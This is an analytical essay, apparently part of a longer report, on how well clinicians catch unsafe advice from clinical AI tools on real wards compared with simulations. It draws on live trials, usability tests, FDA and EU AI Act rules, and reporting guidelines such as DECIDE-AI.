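Nobody has yet shown that doctors catch unsafe AI doses on a real ward as often as they did in a simulated one. A bedside study of the AI Clinician in four London ICUs could have begun to check this, but no results seem to have appeared. Live studies of other tools have measured deaths, length of stay and how often staff used the tool, but not how often staff caught its mistakes. American and European rules both address over-reliance on AI, but neither sets a minimum share of errors that clinicians must catch.

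### What a simulation leaves out

Doctors on a ward have other patients, and caring for them may bring interruptions. If these leave less time to check doses, a simulation without interruptions would overstate how many unsafe doses doctors stop. It would also overstate the AI's influence, both good and bad, if interruptions on the ward keep doctors away from the AI screen.

Doctors at work also make many decisions about the same patient, while the sepsis simulations ask for one and then end the case. This could bias the results in either direction. A gross overdose of noradrenaline raises blood pressure within minutes, so the monitor would sound an alarm and the nurse could turn the pump down. Missing such an error in the mock ward may therefore look more dangerous than it would be. Small errors are different because they can add up. Suppose a system recommends 10% more noradrenaline every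 hour, and the doctor accepts each step as reasonable. After eight hours, the dose has more than doubled:

$$1.1^8 \approx 2.1$$

A simulation with one decision per patient can't show whether doctors would notice.

Doctors on a ward find out what happened to their patients. This should help them recognise gross errors, whose effects they can see on the monitor, but do little for subtle ones. If a bad dosing habit raised the risk of death from 20% to 25%, even a formal comparison would need about 1,100 patients in each group to detect the difference reliably. Hospitals can add other feedback. In a 2026 randomised trial described by Clinical Trials Arena, a language model gave physicians near-real-time feedback on how well they followed a sepsis protocol. Doctors can learn from such feedback that a step is missing, but not whether the dose was right where the protocol leaves it open.

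Simulated sessions are also too short for habits to form. After months of sensible advice, doctors would probably check it less, so the stop rate measured in simulation would be too high for real wards. If the advice were poor for months, they would learn to ignore the system. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, a review, reports that the widely used Epic Sepsis Model caught only 33% of sepsis cases in an independent test and only 12% of its alerts were right. Staff who get about seven false alarms for every true one have good reason to stop reading them, and would then miss the true ones.

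Finally, doctors can't be sued for what they decide in a simulation. In a British project, clinicians and actors playing patients agreed that the clinician will be liable whatever happens, according to a white paper by Shared CAIRE. Doctors who believe this would probably stay closer to normal practice at work than in a simulation, and reject unusual advice more often, whether or not it is safe. But if hospitals came to expect doctors to follow an approved system, doctors could feel pressure to accept its advice, because one who overruled it and lost the patient would have to justify that decision.

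### The same doctors in tests and at work

Few studies compare what clinicians do in a test with what they do at work, and the best-known ones don't involve AI advice. In *Measuring the Quality of Physician Practice by Using Clinical Vignettes* (2004), Peabody and colleagues gave written cases to 116 American physicians in outpatient clinics and sent actors with the same complaints to see them unannounced. On average, the physicians provided 68% of the recommended care in the written cases and 73% with the actors. Their medical records for the actors' visits showed only 63%, partly because doctors don't write everything down. The written cases therefore gave a reasonable estimate of the care physicians provided.

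The mammogram study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe shows a much larger gap. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers during routine work but 12% in the test session, where cancer was common.

These results are compatible. A written case tests whether doctors know what to do, and they mostly apply that knowledge at work. Vigilance depends on how often something goes wrong, and a test changes that frequency. Catching an unsafe dose requires both knowledge and vigilance. If misses rose from the mock ward to a real one by the same factor as in the mammogram study, doctors would let through about 42% of gross dosing errors instead of 17%. This is only a rough illustration, since gross overdoses are probably harder to overlook.

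### The AI Clinician at the bedside

The AI Clinician's developers planned to move from simulation to real patients in stages. In the first live study, XP1, the system ran in "shadow mode". The doctors treating the patients never saw its doses, so the study put nobody at risk. Other intensive care doctors, who were off duty, saw recent patients' data and chose doses before and after seeing the AI's recommendation. They also rated the AI's dose on a five-point scale from "certainly too low" to "certainly too high", according to MedPath's *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System*. XP1 was in effect a vignette study with current patients.

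The plan for the second study, XP2, was for doctors in four London ICUs to see the system's doses for their own patients in real time. The investigators would ask them whether they would change their prescription, and also, "Would you intervene if the AI dose was to be administered automatically?" (registry entry, reproduced in Syfrah, 2023). The second question is nearly the same as the stop question used in the mock ward, so XP2 could show whether doctors answer differently when the patient is real.

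The comparison would still be limited because, under XP2's plan, doctors would see the AI's real doses, with no planted errors and no panel to label doses safe or unsafe. If about 2% of the doses were hazardous, 500 assessments would include only ten of them, far too few to estimate reliably how often doctors stop hazardous doses. The study could better show how doctors respond to ordinary advice. In the mock ward, they stopped 29% of safe doses. If doctors at the bedside wanted to stop 60% of the AI's doses, the mock ward's safe advice would look unrealistically easy to accept. XP2 was also open only to senior registrars, fellows and consultants, so it would not show how the most junior doctors respond.

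The investigators expected 64 participants and planned to finish in June 2023. The registry entry has not changed since February 2023, and Syfrah lists the study's status as unknown. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*, another copy of the entry, still lists the study as not yet enrolling. XP2 was supposed to prepare for a large randomised trial of whether the system improves patients' outcomes.

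### Alerts that reached real patients

The evidence from real wards is much better for warning systems than for dosing systems, but it is mixed. The best-known trial of a kidney-injury alert had a more complicated result than the harm Festor and colleagues describe. In *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, Wilson and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 6,030 patients in six American hospitals to an alert group, whose doctors received alerts, or a group whose doctors did not. The alert applied a fixed rule to blood tests and didn't use AI. Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients in the alert group and 20.9% in the other group had worsening kidney injury, needed dialysis or died.

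At the two non-teaching hospitals among the six, 15.6% of patients died with the alert and 8.6% without it. These hospitals had only about an eighth of the trial's patients, so the difference may be partly chance, and the trial didn't establish its cause. The difference is still a reason for hospitals not to assume that an alert that appears harmless is safe everywhere.

A much larger AI project reported fewer deaths. The Epic Deterioration Index estimates from a patient's electronic record how likely they are to get seriously worse. Eleven hospitals in New Jersey connected it to their rapid response teams, the critical care staff who go to patients deteriorating on ordinary wards. Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, explains how it works:

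1. The software recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes from 31 items, including vital signs, laboratory results and nurses' assessments.
2. If the score rises above 60, it sends an alert to the team's mobile devices.
3. It holds the alert back if the patient is already getting intensive or comfort care, or has had a rapid response or sepsis alert in the past six hours.

Thomas Nahass and colleagues compared 23,132 high-risk patients from before and after the change. The death rate fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, and the share of stays with a rapid response call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, according to Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*. Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

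Pennic writes that the study "proved" the alerts caused the improvement, but a before-and-after comparison can't establish cause. The raw figures show 24% lower odds of death. Adjusting for differences in the patients' risk shrinks the reduction to 18%, so part of the improvement came about because the later patients were less sick. Other differences between the two periods may remain. For instance, if nurses recorded more observations after their training, more mildly ill patients might have crossed the threshold, which would have lowered the death rate in the high-risk group without anyone getting better care.

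The extra calls are also unlikely to explain the whole improvement. Taking 18% off the original odds would bring deaths from 23.1% down to about 19.8%, or 3.3 fewer deaths per 100 patients. Calls rose by 12.2 per 100. If the extra calls alone had saved these patients, more than one in four would have had to prevent a death:

$$\frac{3.3}{12.2} \approx 0.27$$

That is implausibly high. Calling earlier for patients who would have had a call anyway may have helped, and the investigators credit staff education, greater awareness and the alerts. Stephen O'Mahony, a senior author, attributes the benefit to the partnership around the algorithm rather than to the algorithm itself.

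*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024), an earlier study of the same index, followed 9,938 patients at one academic hospital and reported a 10.4-point reduction in a combined outcome of rapid response calls, transfers to intensive care and cardiac arrests. That study counted fewer calls as a success, whereas the intended result in New Jersey was more calls. A call can mean that staff noticed a problem early or that they failed to prevent it, so the number of calls alone is a weak measure of safety.

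A randomised trial described in NEJM Journal Watch gives stronger evidence that warnings can help. It assigned 74 hospital units in two health systems, with about 60,000 admissions, to use an early-warning algorithm or not. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% in units with the algorithm and 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. The algorithm uses what nurses write in the record. If nurses came to rely on it and wrote less, it would have less information to use, and a short simulation couldn't reveal this problem.

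The best-known live result for sepsis alerts is harder to interpret. Adams and colleagues studied TREWS, an alert used in a project with over 590,000 patient encounters. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they didn't. But clinicians decided which alerts to act on. They may have responded more slowly on busier wards or when symptoms were confusing, and those patients could have done worse with any alert system.

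### Doctors who stopped opening the tool

These benefits depend on clinicians continuing to use the tool. In the emergency department of Rambam hospital in Haifa, clinicians largely stopped using SHAKED, a decision-support system built on several language models. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026), published in *Nature Medicine* in August, reports on a four-week pilot of the system, and Yesil (2026) gives the main results in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*. The study covered 1,138 patients in two parallel units, one with the system and one without.

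Doctors' use of the system fell from 68% to 30% over the study period. Each additional hour of a shift also lowered the odds that a doctor would open it by 28% (95% interval 17% to 38%). If the odds kept falling at that rate, a doctor with a 68% chance of opening the system at the start of a shift would have a 36% chance after four hours and a 13% chance after eight.

Yesil attributes the decline within shifts to fatigue, which is plausible, but the odds ratio doesn't identify the cause. The department may have been busier later in the shift, or doctors may have spent those hours finishing cases they had already discussed with the system. The odds of doctors using it were about three times as high for radiology consultations, which suggests that they used it when they thought it was worth the effort. The fall over four weeks might also reflect novelty wearing off.

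SHAKED did not change how long patients stayed, which averaged 4.9 hours in both units. Specialist consultations were 9.4 minutes shorter with SHAKED, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.077). The developers claim larger effects. According to Technion UK (2026), they say it shortened the time needed to admit patients by an hour and the wait for specialists by 25 minutes. Those figures cover six months of use and include the children's department, so they don't directly contradict the study, but the study is better evidence because it had a comparison unit. However, it did not randomise doctors or patients, and the registry entry copied by Syfrah (2025) lists it as observational.

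Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs appropriate, and the investigators found no adverse events. These results are reassuring about the software, but they provide almost no evidence on whether doctors catch its errors. If half the patients were in the unit with SHAKED and doctors opened it for half of those, they would have seen advice for about 285 patients. At one inappropriate output in 100, the advice would have been inappropriate for about three of them. A live study of a good system would have to be very large to measure how people respond to bad advice.

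Use of an AI tool doesn't necessarily fall sharply over time. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant that searches and summarises records at a European university hospital. After a one-month pilot with 28 physicians, 1,028 people used it over five months, more than half of them at least weekly. Yuksel calls this sustained use, but the average user seems to have been much less active than the pilot physicians, with about three conversations a month (14,910 in total) compared with about 17 (482 in total). The pilot physicians may have been unusually keen, and some later users probably joined partway through.

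Voluntary feedback also dropped once use became routine, so a hospital that relies on staff to report the AI's mistakes will hear about fewer of them as people get used to it. Yuksel recommends automated monitoring as well.

### What a simulation would have predicted

Simulations could have predicted parts of these results:

| Live result | What a simulation could have shown | What it would have missed |
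|---|---|---|
| Kidney alerts brought no overall benefit | Whether doctors change treatment after an alert | More deaths in two of the six hospitals |
| Rapid response calls rose and deaths fell | Whether a team understands the alert and examines the patient properly | How often teams respond during normal work, and whether patients survive |
| Doctors opened SHAKED less and less | Whether the advice is worth the time it takes to read | The decline over four weeks |

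The decline within shifts is the easiest of the missing results to simulate. Investigators could have doctors work a full eight-hour shift in a mock ward and plant unsafe doses early and late. This would be expensive, but it could show whether tired doctors ignore the AI or open it and accept whatever it recommends, which the Haifa study can't. Simulation had already given some warning that clinicians might not wait for advice. In a third of decisions in the trauma experiment, participants moved on before the recommendation appeared.

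### Finding the button

Regulators already rely on one kind of simulation, the usability test. Before a medical device goes on sale, its developer asks people like its future users to do typical tasks with it, to find out whether they can operate it without serious mistakes. *Usability Evaluation of a Central Monitoring System with AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction* (Oh, Kim and Jang, 2026) reports a usability test with 22 South Korean intensive care nurses, who had nearly 14 years' experience on average.

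The system scores a patient's risk of cardiac arrest from 0 to 100 and updates the score every 30 minutes. By default, a score above 40 sets off an alarm, and a score above 70 sets off a more serious one. Each nurse had 15 minutes of training, waited ten minutes, and then spent 20 minutes on 18 tasks at a mock ICU nurses' station. The investigators wanted at least 70% of nurses to succeed.

| Task | Nurses who succeeded |
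|---|---|
| Read the patient's current score | 100% |
| Pause an alarm (critical) | 100% |
| Check an alarm's severity and the heart rate (critical) | 91% |
| Check an alarm's severity and the breathing rate (critical) | 73% |
| Find the history of heart-rhythm alarms | 68% |
| Find how the score has changed over time | 55% |
| Set the score's two alarm thresholds | 45% |

A task is critical if a mistake could lead to death or permanent injury. The success rate across all 18 tasks was 90%, including nurses who made an error and corrected it themselves, or who had difficulty but finished.

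The test was useful for finding faults. Twelve of the 22 nurses couldn't set the thresholds, mainly because the button was hard to see, which a developer can fix. Oddly, the investigators didn't class this task as critical, even though the alarm may not sound for a patient who is about to arrest if somebody leaves the threshold too high.

The critical tasks passed with an average of 88%, but one came close to failing. Six nurses did not check the alarm's severity and the breathing rate correctly, and one more failure would have put that task below the 70% goal. Oh and colleagues attribute the errors in reading severity to the change in colours, from red, yellow and cyan on the nurses' previous system to red, flashing yellow and steady yellow on the new one. They expect training and practice to solve the problem, but nurses who move between wards with different monitors might continue to mix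 up the colours.

The score was correct in all 18 tasks. The nurses had to find and read it, but nobody asked them whether they believed it. A nurse who read "20" correctly and then left a patient about to arrest would still pass. The 90% therefore measures how well nurses can operate the monitor, and it can't be compared with the mock ward's 83%.

The published description suggests several ways to test nurses' judgement with the same equipment. The software calculates its score from age, blood pressure, pulse, breathing rate and temperature, but apparently not oxygen saturation, which the bedside monitor also displays. Investigators could show a patient whose oxygen level is falling while the score stays low, and see whether the nurse calls for help. They could also have a patient's blood pressure collapse 22 minutes after the last update, when the score is out of date. To catch either problem,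 a nurse would have to doubt the score. The score's trend might help, but ten of the 22 nurses couldn't find it.

Oh and colleagues say they couldn't assess how the failures affected patient safety, and they call for studies of whether the score helps staff make decisions and respond in time.

### What the law requires

US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation themselves, so that they don't rely mainly on the software. In its guidance on the exemption, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reasons that a clinician who must act urgently has no time for this review and is more likely to accept the output uncritically. Software for time-critical decisions therefore falls outside the exemption. The FDA relaxed other parts of the guidance in January 2026, mainly for software that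 gives a single recommendation, but kept this principle.

A system that recommends noradrenaline for a patient in shock would be hard to present as non-urgent, so the FDA would probably treat it as a device. Less urgent software can be exempt, on the assumption that clinicians who see the reasons for a recommendation will notice when those reasons are bad. Experiments so far have given little support for this assumption. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, heatmaps that exposed a biased model's faulty reasoning barely improved clinicians' diagnoses.

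Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. The design must also enable those people to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output, which the Act calls automation bias. A program that recommends vasopressor doses would almost certainly count as high-risk, because EU law treats software that guides such treatment as a medical device that needs outside approval.

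These duties don't apply yet. According to *The National Law Review*, an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, and to 2 December 2027 for other high-risk systems.

Article 14 describes what a system's design should make possible, which is less demanding than requiring proof that the design works. Awareness of automation bias doesn't reliably prevent it. In the Pakistani trial, errors planted in ChatGPT's output misled physicians despite their training. A developer could plausibly satisfy the article with an on-screen warning, a clear display and a stop button, without measuring how often doctors press the button when they should.

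### What researchers ask of each other

Reporting guidelines cover human behaviour in more detail than the law does, but they have no legal force. DECIDE-AI, which Vasey and colleagues published in 2022, is a checklist for early studies of AI decision support with real clinicians and patients. Investigators who follow it report how often users agreed with the AI, why they departed from its advice, what errors occurred, and how easily people learned to use it. The SHAKED investigators describe their pilot as a DECIDE-AI stage 1 evaluation, and the journal's summary includes the declining use alongside the safety result. Without a record of use, the null result on length of stay would be much harder to interpret. But DECIDE-AI sets no pass mark, and a study can report everything on the list without including any cases where the AI's advice was wrong.

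Yeh, Shih and colleagues (2026) developed a newer framework specifically for generative AI in intensive care, and had specialists from several countries validate it by consensus (*The IMPACT framework for evaluating generative AI in critical care*). Consensus can show that experts consider the criteria relevant, but only results from simulations or patients can show whether tools that meet them are safer.

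The AI Clinician's developers have tried to produce evidence that regulators could use. The University of York's *Safety of the AI clinician* describes a joint project to review British and American requirements, define how a sepsis dosing system must behave, and test it in safe settings before it reaches patients. Imperial College London presents this work as a model that other developers could copy. The work could help regulators because a system's accuracy alone doesn't tell them what happens when it is wrong. So far, the project's published comparisons have mostly examined the AI's doses by themselves, and the mock ward tested only gross errors.

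Another proposal is to survey clinicians online before any live use. In *Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS*, a protocol from the University of Pennsylvania, clinicians review treatment plans for sepsis and for acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung injury. They try to tell whether an AI or a human wrote each plan, and rate how safe and appropriate it seems. The investigators expect this "Clinician Turing Test" to inform decisions about live testing without the cost or risk of using the system on patients. The test should expose plans that no doctor would write. But a harmful plan could pass if it resembles one a doctor might write, and clinicians would have the most trouble catching that kind of plan on a ward.
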